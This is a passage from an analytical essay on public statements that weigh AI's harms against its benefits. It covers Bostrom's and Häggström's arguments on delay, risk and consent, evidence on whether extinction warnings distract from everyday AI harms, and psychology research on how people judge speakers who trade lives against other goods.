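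Marc Andreessen wrote, unprompted, in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The word "any" makes this claim too broad. Even on the very generous assumption that superintelligence would end all death on the day it launched, a month's delay would lead to about 5 million deaths. The delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points (5 million ÷ 8 billion). Bostrom, who is also concerned about the 170,000 deaths a day, recommends a pause in many of the cases he considers.

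Andreessen's claim is weaker still for AI that falls short of superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that such systems would reduce death rates quickly, because many new treatments need long clinical trials before they reach most patients. By calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", Andreessen also ignores the difference between killing and failing to save. A drug regulator who asks for another trial is not generally considered a murderer, even though she knows that some patients may die waiting for the results.

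### Consent

The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy decides for himself, but Häggström objects in his reply that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He had already developed this objection in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), before Bostrom's paper appeared. There he imagines a taxi driver who sees a bridge starting to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing them all. Any sane family would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Altman, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people his products might endanger.

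The two gambles offer very different prizes, a trivial five minutes and a cure for ageing, but people also differ widely in the risk they would accept for the same prize. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose limit is a 2% chance of extinction, which he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström's own limit is well below the double-digit risk he thinks the world already faces. He adds that accepting a 2% risk for each new model separately would soon produce a much larger total risk. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

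Medical consent doesn't work well as a model for projects that affect everybody, because if each person had a veto, as each patient does, nobody could build a dam or an airport. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2026 he suggested that the minimum should be the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

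Someone dying of cancer could answer that nobody asked her to agree to a delay either. She would gladly take a gamble that a healthy majority might vote down. Bostrom worries about this in a footnote, imagining that the people who control a launch are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry, so each generation postpones it again. Her reply has some force against a permanent ban. But it doesn't justify a company choosing for both her and the majority, and a vote would at least let her argue her case.

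### Who gains and who profits

Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has a yearly risk of dying of about 0.07%, so she would risk little by waiting ten years, while a cancer patient could die in that time. Bostrom argues that society should launch sooner if it gives extra weight to the worst off.

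This argument reverses the usual complaint that the privileged gamble with other people's lives, and critics of AI companies should take it seriously. But it assumes that the cures would reach poor people, and Bostrom says his paper does not cover which countries and individuals would profit most. Poor people have reason to doubt that the cures would reach them, since they already wait longer than rich people for existing medicines. People's preferences also don't always follow their life expectancy. Based on life expectancy alone, Häggström, at 58, would be keener on speed than his students, but he cares about future generations. Bostrom acknowledges that a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake.

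The most prominent people arguing that AI's harms are worth accepting for its benefits also stand to make money. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Altman runs one. Fortune (2026) put Waymo's value at $126 billion. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, notes that Anthropic was building ever more powerful agents while preparing a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Bostrom's case is different because he has made his full argument public, including the formulas, but he discussed it in November 2026 on the podcast of Andreessen's investment firm.

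A speaker who profits from a technology can still weigh its harms and benefits correctly, but the profit matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for the figures. If Waymo releases full data, outsiders can compare its crashes with those of human drivers on the same streets, and Mawakana said that the company should be accountable for transparency. Nobody can check a promise that superintelligence will cure ageing, so an investor who makes that promise deserves more suspicion than a carmaker whose crash record can be checked.

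### Choices that nobody says aloud

Defenders of these statements reply that every policy accepts some deaths. Setting a motorway speed limit of 70 miles an hour instead of 50 makes journeys faster and causes more fatal crashes, but ministers don't announce that trade-off. A regulator who approves a drug with a rare deadly side effect makes a similar one. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends judging AI with the ordinary tools used for housing, medicine and even war. If such choices are unavoidable, it seems better to be open about them, because citizens can then dispute the numbers.

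The reply is a good defence of saying that society should accept some harm, but it is weaker when a chief executive is the one saying it. The minister can lose an election over the speed limit, and the regulator has to publish her reasons and answer to the courts. In the United States, a public fund compensates people injured by certain vaccines. A chief executive offers no similar accountability or compensation unless his company also accepts liability and outside inspection.

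Officials may also have learned to keep quiet for good reason. In October 2026, a dispute arose over the harm threshold in a draft AI law that Anthropic supported. The law would have let regulators block a model's release if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* said that, in Anthropic's opinion, AI should be "permitted to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people".

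That misreads the threshold, which would determine when a regulator could stop a release in advance. A company whose model killed 49 people could still face lawsuits and prosecution. But Zeteo was right that somebody had picked 50 over 10 or 500, and that Anthropic, which the rule would bind, had helped promote the number. If the drafters had written "serious harm" instead, officials would have had to choose a figure later for each model, probably in meetings attended by company lawyers but not journalists.

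## Do warnings of catastrophe draw concern away from everyday harms?

The draft AI law that Zeteo attacked would have let regulators block a model only if it threatened large-scale harm. A wrongful arrest or a single suicide would not reach that threshold. People who put present victims first expect results like this when public debate centers on extinction. In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

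The claim that warnings of catastrophe draw concern away from everyday harms can mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about biased software, that journalists and legislators give it less attention, or that funders give less money to people working on it. Evidence for one of these effects doesn't settle whether the others occur. Voters could keep worrying about facial recognition while a committee dropped a bill to regulate it, and a foundation could cut a grant that few voters had heard of.

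*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the usual argument for distraction into three steps: hype and investment in AI have grown, talk of extinction caused the growth, and the growth takes attention from present harms. The first step is easy to accept. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth than talk of extinction, since it attracted investors and also made people afraid of where the investment might lead. Any test of the argument therefore has to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the technology.

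### What people worry about

An experiment can test whether warnings of catastrophe draw concern away from everyday harms by giving the warnings to some people and not others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

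One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as discrimination or misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

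The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The same headlines had these effects on ratings of everyday harms:

| Rating of everyday harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
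| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some positive results by chance. After they corrected for this, only the February increase was clearly different from zero.

The fall of 0.42 points in May is the result closest to what the critics fear. It means that people who had just read about extinction thought harms such as bias or lost jobs would matter less if they happened. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance. In June the fall disappeared. The June p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

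But the May and June studies differed in two ways. In May, half the participants were British, and each person rated one statement of each kind. In June, all the participants were American, and each rated every statement. The results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so one of these changes may have affected them.

In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing everyday harms than existential ones, and that everyday harms were more likely. Gilardi concluded that people are "much more worried" about present risks. That fits the likelihood ratings, but participants rated the impact of the two about equally. Few people can think misinformation would be as bad as extinction, so both probably ended up near the top of a scale too short to show one as thousands of times worse than the other.

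The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss everyday harms. They don't show what years of such headlines do, because participants read only five before answering questions, and by 2024 many in the control group had probably already seen plenty of warnings. Participants could also give both dangers a nine, so the ratings measure how concerned they were about each danger but not how prominent it was in their minds.

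The experiments also did not directly test harm trade-off statements. The first group read warnings of catastrophe, whereas Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that other people's concerns were less "existentially serious". A speaker could reasonably cite Hoes and Gilardi to defend the extinction statement, but their results offer much less support for Hinton's remark.

A better test would follow the same people for months. One group would regularly read warnings, another would read explicit rankings of harms, and a third would read neither. Researchers would then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget among problems, and again several weeks after the reading stopped.

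### What journalists and lawmakers attend to

Counts of news stories give little evidence that extinction dominates coverage of AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news articles from around the world, about 52% of articles mentioned risks to society and 34% mentioned risks to legal rights, while no more than 9% in any region mentioned existential threats. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that reporters at three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

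The mix of harms covered depends partly on the outlet. According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets gave misinformation almost the same share of their coverage, 21.6% and 20.8%. But when right-leaning outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control. These counts also treat every article alike, regardless of length or prominence.

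Early evidence from the months after the spring 2023 warnings is mixed. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections. The Bletchley summit gives the critics more support, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing international and national processes were the best place to address present harms. This is a sensible way to plan one summit, but a government could use the same reasoning to leave everyday harms to another meeting every time.

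Public interest in the critics did not collapse either. Google searches for Gebru, Bender, Whittaker and Buolamwini were about as common after the warnings as before, or more common. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time. In a simple statistical model of the searches, a rise in interest in existential risk is associated with a moderate rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a moderate fall for copyright, and little change for most other topics. But most searches for copyright are not about AI, and ChatGPT was raising interest in nearly everything connected with it. Some of the new followers may also have been more interested in Bender's opinion of the extinction statement than in her views on wage theft.

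More recent laws are mostly about everyday harms. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts 136 that American states had passed by November of that year, 65 of them on deepfakes. Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports another 109 by 1 July 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots. Most of those 14 build on earlier rules that require companies to tell users the chatbot is not human and to address risks such as self-harm. By then, only California and New York had laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess the most serious risks, and Illinois legislators had passed a similar bill that included yearly outside audits.

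The number of laws is a crude measure of legislative attention, because one law on frontier models may take up more of a legislature's time than ten on deepfakes. Most of the 2025 laws also imposed no duties on private companies. Many only banned particular uses of AI or set rules for public agencies.

No broad bill against algorithmic discrimination passed in 2025. Virginia's governor vetoed one, and Colorado, which had passed the first such law in 2024, delayed it and then cut it back heavily in 2026. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such protections. Buolamwini and Gebru are best known for studying discrimination, so the timing of these setbacks seems to support the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from everyday harms.

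There is evidence of other causes, however. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", but exempted laws on child safety and data centres. States then passed many laws on those subjects. Trump's administration also opposed state rules on frontier models, so campaigners against discrimination and campaigners against extinction shared an opponent. Colorado's trouble began before the order, when its legislators could not agree on a compromise in 2025.

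*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 684 federal laws, proposals and other documents dating from January 2020 to January 2026. Of these, 123 mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities, 87 mentioned unfair discrimination, and 36 mentioned inequality and worse jobs. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which is the core of the extinction argument, appeared in 38. Detailed measures appeared in 37 of the 87 documents on discrimination and 10 of the 38 on conflicting goals. Attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security came up in 332 documents, so if anything is drawing federal attention away from bias and lost jobs, it may be cybersecurity.

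Such totals can miss influence on the agenda. Loi and colleagues point to a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy through a year of "Insight Forums". The placement shows access, but to show distraction one would have to know which subjects the forums dropped and why. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

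Researchers could sort hearings and bills by subject and month, then compare legislatures that heard a great deal from the AI safety community with similar ones that heard little. If the hours spent on discrimination fell only in the first group, and only after a surge in warnings, critics would have strong evidence that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from everyday harms. Researchers could also ask committee staff which bills ran out of time.

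### Who gets the money

Shortly after the warnings of 2023, organisations working on present harms were raising more money than before. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under Ford's 2021 grant. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Grants take months to arrange, so these could not have reflected much change in donors' priorities.

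Larger commitments followed in October 2025, when ten foundations including Ford and MacArthur started Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes it as a five-year programme covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute.

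Money for AI safety has grown much faster. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Humanity AI averages $100 million a year, less than a tenth of that. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is 320 times Humanity AI's grant to DAIR.

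The amounts in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) total about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Many are estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The two categories also overlap, since Manifund includes the OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience, which covers AI's effects on young people. Humanity AI accounts for only part of what governments and charities spend on everyday harms, so the real gap may be smaller than tenfold.

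Funding for both causes has grown, so a widening gap between them isn't evidence that one took money from the other. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who also support global health and farm animal welfare. Any money it withdrew from AI safety would more likely go to those areas than to work on everyday AI harms. It is increasing its grants in those areas too, and by default it donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

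Competition may be stiffer within AI safety budgets. Loi and colleagues argue that research on chatbots that manipulate people's emotions can miss out on funding when existential risk takes up much of the money for alignment. Work on catastrophic risks and work on everyday harms could also compete for staff. Coefficient Giving says its main limit is staff time, and it encourages organisations it funds to pay higher salaries to attract talent. An engineer who might have checked welfare software for errors could take one of those jobs instead, and this loss would not appear in grant data.

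Foundations could help settle this question by publishing which applications they turned down and why. Researchers could ask donors who recently took up AI safety what they supported before, and trace where the people those donors hired had previously worked.

### Complements or substitutes

Some people argue that worry about one AI harm tends to increase worry about others, since learning a second reason to fear a product seldom makes the first less frightening. In Hoes and Gilardi's February experiment, extinction headlines slightly raised people's sense of how much everyday harm AI could do, which fits this view, though the increase in June was too small to rely on.

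Narayanan, who rejects the case for extinction by superintelligence, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think warnings of catastrophe distract from everyday harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had repeatedly benefited from each other since Biden's executive order on AI, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

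Loi and colleagues accept that work on catastrophic harms and work on everyday harms could in theory complement each other, but not while one side relies on longtermist calculations. Even people who think the two are complementary concede that someone with a fixed pool of money has to choose between them.

Both sides can be right if warnings of catastrophe increase the total attention paid to AI. Suppose a committee spends ten days a year on AI, eight of them on everyday harms. After a wave of warnings, it spends thirty days on AI, twelve of them on everyday harms. The share for everyday harms has fallen from 80% to 40%, which looks like distraction, but a campaigner against faulty welfare software has four more days to make her case. If the committee has time for only one bill before the session ends, however, she has to compete for it with campaigners concerned about extinction.

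Some people worried about extinction think campaigns about everyday harms weaken warnings of catastrophe. They believe the Trump administration came to distrust the word "safety" because it associated the word with campaigns against bias, and that this made officials less willing to hear about loss of control. They also complain that when a speaker lists several dangers, opponents attack the least convincing and ignore the rest. If that happens often, a campaigner against either kind of harm has a reason to speak about it alone, even if the public can worry about both.

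## How people judge a speaker who weighs lives against other goods

When a speaker compares harms, listeners also draw conclusions about her, and they may trust her less even if her calculations are correct. A campaigner who warns about only one harm avoids this risk. Psychologists and an economist have tested how people judge such comparisons using stories about hospitals, pandemics, gas leaks and dangerous cars. None of their participants judged someone talking about AI, so applying the results to AI is an inference.

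### From a comparison to a character

Suppose an executive says that society should accept 1,000 deaths from his product because it will prevent 10,000. A listener can seldom check the 10,000, but she can ask what sort of person would say this. She has learned that he would let some people die to save more, and she doesn't know whether her children would be among those who die. If a statistician later confirms the 10,000, she has reason to think the executive competent, but this doesn't address her worry about his goodwill. She may then doubt him on other subjects where she has to take his word.

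Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, consider this inference sensible. A strict consequentialist, someone who judges actions only by their results, would steal a friend's laptop and sell it if the money would save children's lives. People want friends and colleagues who keep their commitments even when breaking them would do more good, so evidence that someone is a consequentialist is evidence about how that person might treat them.

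In one of their experiments, participants read about someone who thought a scientist should inject her lab assistants with untested substances, at the cost of a life, to find a vaccine that would save many. Others read about someone who thought this was wrong. On seven-point scales, participants rated the two as about equally altruistic (4.80 and 4.68) and equally competent. But they rated the person who approved of the injections as much more driven by strategic motives (5.38 against 2.43), less moral and less warm.

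In an earlier version of this experiment, the person who objected to the killing acknowledged the lives the vaccine could save, while the person who approved of it didn't mention any duty to the assistants. The gap between their morality ratings was about twice as large in that version, relative to the spread of the ratings. The samples were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that listeners dislike a speaker partly for not seeming to notice the loss.

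The psychologist Philip Tetlock has another explanation, which covers people who consider a trade without making it. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a value sacred when a community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods. On their account, being a parent or a friend partly means refusing to make certain comparisons. A mother who refused to sell her child because the price was too low would still have failed as a mother.

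### A child against a million dollars

A taboo trade-off weighs something sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money, while a tragic trade-off weighs two sacred things against each other, such as two lives. Tetlock and his co-authors expected people to condemn a man who thought for a long time about a taboo trade-off, even if he chose rightly, and to respect a man who thought just as long about a tragic one.

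The researchers gave 228 people a story about Robert, a manager at a large hospital. In the tragic versions, Robert has one liver for two equally sick boys, five-year-old Johnny and a six-year-old. In the taboo versions, he can pay $1,000,000 for Johnny's transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it very difficult and needed a lot of time and thought. They combined participants' ratings of his decision into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

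| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny, over $1,000,000 for the hospital | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| $1,000,000 for the hospital, over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny, over the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| The other boy, over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Nearly everyone thought it was right for Robert to save Johnny at the hospital's expense, but outrage more than doubled if he thought about it for a long time first. When he kept the money instead, participants were angry however long he took, and the small difference in outrage between quick and slow decisions could be chance. When he had to choose which of two boys would get the only liver, taking a long time to decide lowered outrage by about a point, whichever boy he saved.

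The study had only about 28 people for each version of the story. The story always described a quick decision as an easy one, so nobody can tell whether speed or ease mattered more. The study also concerned medicine, where people have firm ideas about what a hospital owes a sick child.

The million dollars would have paid for equipment and doctors that might well have saved more than one patient. But the story didn't mention those patients, so participants weighed a boy against a budget. Sam Altman's phrase "the benefits of this technology" has the same weakness. Some of those benefits may be cures that save lives, but a listener who hears only "benefits" may think of convenience and share prices.

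Audiences also differ in what they consider taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock's team recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them about buying and selling such things as body organs, votes and adoption rights. Outrage at these trades averaged 4.48, against 2.68 for everyday purchases such as food or a house. Libertarians hardly minded, though there were only 12 of them. Someone whose colleagues are comfortable putting a price on such things may therefore misjudge how a comparison will sound to other people.

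Outrage extended slightly beyond the person who proposed the sale. The students also rated a student politician who had merely refused to oppose funding for a group that invited a speaker who favoured selling adoption rights. Those who felt more outrage about taboo trade-offs tended to judge him more harshly, although the correlation was modest (about 0.3).

In the hospital study, people who had read a taboo version were more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than people who had read a tragic one (4.88 against 4.06). The researchers think that merely contemplating such a bargain makes people want to reaffirm their values. They concede that participants might instead have decided that hospitals needed more help. If the first explanation is right, some of the people who denounce a speaker in public are showing where they stand, and correcting their figures won't stop them.

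*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. A speaker who names the patients on the other side of the trade-off may therefore get a fairer hearing. A dishonest speaker can use the same method to win support for a bad trade-off.

### Leaders in a pandemic

Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, accept both instrumental harm (harming some people as a means to a greater good for others) and impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone). The public seems to dislike instrumental harm but like impartial beneficence.

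The largest test took place in late 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. For *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), Everett and colleagues showed people in 22 countries what an unnamed leader had said about a current dilemma. Three dilemmas involved instrumental harm: whether to give younger patients priority for ventilators, whether to consider ending a lockdown, and whether to make people wear devices that tracked their movements. Two involved impartial beneficence: whether a country should keep its medicines and protective equipment for its own citizens or send them wherever they would do the most good.

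The researchers then asked participants how trustworthy the leader was and whether they would trust the leader's advice on other issues. Among the 17,591 people in this analysis, leaders who endorsed instrumental harm scored 3.35 out of 7, while those who rejected it scored 4.95. Leaders who endorsed impartial beneficence scored 4.51, against 3.98 for those who put their own citizens first. Endorsing instrumental harm therefore lowered trust three times as much as endorsing impartial beneficence raised it. These figures account for participants' own views on each policy, so disagreement alone does not explain the loss.

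Participants also voted for one of two leaders to manage a group's real donation of $87.89 to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. Of the 12,638 people whose votes counted, 28% chose the leader who endorsed instrumental harm over one who rejected it, and 60% chose the leader who endorsed impartial beneficence over one who didn't. After the researchers adjusted for voters' backgrounds and policy views, the shares were 21% and 50%, so voters still penalized instrumental harm but showed no preference for impartial beneficence.

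One of the researchers' two preplanned analyses of the vote missed their strict threshold for significance, but their further models all gave results in the same direction. Nearly half the participants failed a comprehension check on the voting task, but including them changed the results little. The overall pattern appeared in all 22 countries.

Like Robert's choice, the ventilator dilemma set lives against lives, but the leader who favoured the young still lost trust. Robert chose between two boys without saying that one mattered less, whereas the leader proposed a rule that old people could see would put them at a disadvantage. Someone who ranks AI harms is more like the leader, since he tells a recognisable group of victims that they come second.

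The leader who wanted to consider ending the lockdown said, "Preventing deaths from COVID isn't all that matters." The opposing leader spoke of a duty to protect citizens and refused to sacrifice the most vulnerable. The second speech is warmer as well as more principled, so tone may explain part of the gap. Everett and colleagues also note that the leaders in their study were anonymous, whereas people judge a known politician partly on his record.

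### Strangers before family

The 2018 experiments also tested impartial beneficence in private life. In one story, Susan, a grandmother, has won $2,000 and can pay for her grandson's car repairs or give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation for mosquito nets. In another, Janet, an engineer, can spend the weekend with her lonely mother or help rebuild flooded homes. Giving to the foundation is close to what effective altruists recommend, but 81% of participants thought Susan should pay for the repairs.

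In the first study, 192 participants rated a woman who helped strangers just as moral as one who helped her family (5.93 and 5.91 out of 7), but much less loyal (4.64 against 6.55). They also thought she was less warm, slightly less trustworthy, and likely to make a worse friend and a worse wife. Yet they thought she would make a better president of the United States (5.13 against 4.53).

Everett and colleagues did not reliably replicate the last result, as two later studies in the same paper found no clear difference in how well people expected the two women to govern. The 22-country study is better evidence that people like impartiality in leaders, though its voting results call for some caution. The social penalty was more consistent, with people admiring Susan's generosity in general but not wanting her as a grandmother.

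People also judge helpers by what they sacrifice and gain. *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* reviews evidence that people usually think more highly of help that requires more sacrifice, even when the recipients benefit equally. An unpublished study it cites found that people often think badly of someone who makes money while raising money for charity. Both findings suggest that listeners will think less of a well-paid executive who says his product will save lives, even if he is right, because they can see that he is sacrificing nothing to save those lives.

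None of these experiments tested how people judge someone who favours future generations over the living. The flooded families and the people at risk of malaria were strangers, but they were alive and plainly in need. A longtermist asks listeners to care about people nobody can meet or photograph. The published results don't show whether she would seem as cold as Susan without getting the same credit for generosity, or whether people would see her as a grandparent thinking about her descendants.

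### Listeners who would make the same choice

Earlier experiments mostly found that people trusted deontologists, who believe that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results, more than utilitarians. The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023).

The researchers analysed the answers of 930 North Americans, who could each give a partner up to ten credits. The credits would triple, and the partner would decide how many to return. Before most rounds, the participant learned how the partner had answered a dilemma. In it, gas is leaking into a room of patients in a military hospital, and a doctor can divert it into a room with a single soldier.

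Participants who would have diverted the gas gave about 2.7 credits more to a partner who agreed with them than to one who didn't. Participants who would not have diverted it gave about 1.5 credits less to a partner who would than to one who wouldn't. Because participants placed more trust in partners who shared their answer, and most would have diverted the gas, they trusted utilitarian partners more overall.

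The stakes in the dilemma mattered too, but much less. Participants' trust in a partner who would divert the gas was slightly higher when doing so saved a larger group, or when the gas was lethal rather than painful. Whether the doctor had caused the leak made no detectable difference.

The study used one dilemma, and the researchers excluded about a third of their 1,400 recruits, mostly because of a comprehension question that they later thought confusing. Including those people did not change the conclusions. In a pilot, participants distrusted a person who would push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, but favoured a person who would flood a small town to save a larger one. Even in the trolley case, people who would have pushed the man themselves trusted a partner who agreed.

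The pandemic results still stand, because Everett and colleagues accounted for participants' policy views and still found a large average penalty for instrumental harm across three different dilemmas. Bostyn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers saw a general distrust of utilitarians partly because they picked dilemmas in which most people reject the sacrifice. Most likely, agreement matters a great deal, and a speaker who endorses a sacrifice most people reject faces an additional penalty.

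A speaker can therefore get misleading feedback from colleagues. If a safety researcher at an AI company says that the chance of disaster is worth taking, his colleagues, who have accepted the same risk, may trust him more for his frankness. A parent watching him on television probably hasn't accepted that risk and may not react the same way.

*The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* cites research in which people who expressed utilitarian views seemed less moral than people who expressed no clear view. If that holds for AI, a politician who dodges a question about weighing lives against other goods will sometimes look better than one who answers honestly.

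### Companies that did the sum

Companies face a similar problem when a court reads their calculations. The best-known example is the Ford Pinto. MacCoun recalls in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Ford relied on a cost-benefit analysis to decide against an eleven-dollar safety change to each car, although it expected almost 200 deaths from burns. The revelation caused great controversy.

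Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked whether analysing a risk turns jurors against a company. He surveyed almost 500 people eligible for jury service and gave each a case about a car accident. In some cases the manufacturer had analysed the risk beforehand, and the type of analysis varied. Participants could award punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate the victim.

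A sound risk analysis did not protect companies from punitive damages. An early abstract of the paper says that weighing risk against cost made punitive awards more frequent, while the published abstract says only that even sound analyses "did not reduce the likelihood of punitive damages". The published claim is safer but still surprising, because Viscusi thinks a good analysis should clear a company even of negligence if it shows that a safety improvement costs more than it is worth.

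Jurors punished a company more heavily if it had placed a higher dollar value on life, even though a manufacturer that values a life at $10 million will fix more defects than one that uses $1 million. The jurors seem to have treated the company's figure as a starting point for their award. Regulators work out such values from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

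Viscusi's main example from the courts is the death of Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old who was thrown from a Dodge minivan in 1994 when its rear door opened in a crash. Chrysler, the manufacturer, had examined the latch and left it unchanged. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for new tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a dead child, when they should consider the cost of changing every van and the small chance that any one van will crash this way.

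But the full calculation might not have helped Chrysler. If it had made a million such vans, the new latch would have cost $600,000. At $10 million a life, a 6% chance of preventing one death in the whole fleet would justify that cost. Chrysler maintained that the latch posed no significant risk, but a juror who disagreed could have reached the same verdict from the calculation without being outraged.

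Viscusi treats the penalty as a bias. Another explanation is that jurors were punishing the company for knowing about the danger when it made its choice, and that the analysis was their evidence of what it knew. Most people think it worse to sell a product knowing that it may kill than to sell it out of carelessness, and punitive damages depend largely on that difference.

Mock jurors who answer a survey also don't hear a trial or deliberate together. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi reports an experiment in which mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost, but the size of the award depended on how lawyers presented the analysis. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, he found that state judges were less likely than jurors to think a product should carry no risk. Training or experience may therefore make people more tolerant of such calculations.

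Punishing companies for writing down a trade-off can lead them to stop doing so. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* suggests that this may have happened at General Motors, which had a lax safety culture before it recalled cars with faulty ignition switches. Car makers had seen juries make huge awards against companies that analysed risks, and may have responded by avoiding the analysis, even though they still had to decide how much safety to build into each car.

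### Predictions for the four kinds of AI statement

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes the closest experiment on AI, which tested whether specific warnings about AI's risks lower people's trust in chatbots as a source of health information. Researchers may also have measured how harm trade-off statements about AI affect trust in the people who make them, but the predictions below come from the work on medicine, pandemics and cars.

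People who profit from AI are likely to lose the most trust when they say its harms should be accepted. Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things" set unnamed victims against vague benefits, so it sounded like a taboo trade-off. It also endorsed instrumental harm, and Altman runs the company that would gain. The closest parallel from the pandemic is Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, who thought old people might be "willing to take a chance" with their lives if it left their grandchildren better off. His remark caused widespread outrage.

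Tekedra Mawakana of Waymo should have been judged less harshly, because she was answering a question about lives lost and lives saved. But some people heard only that a robot would kill somebody and that the company expected to get away with it. A headline can make a tragic trade-off look like a taboo one by leaving out the lives saved.

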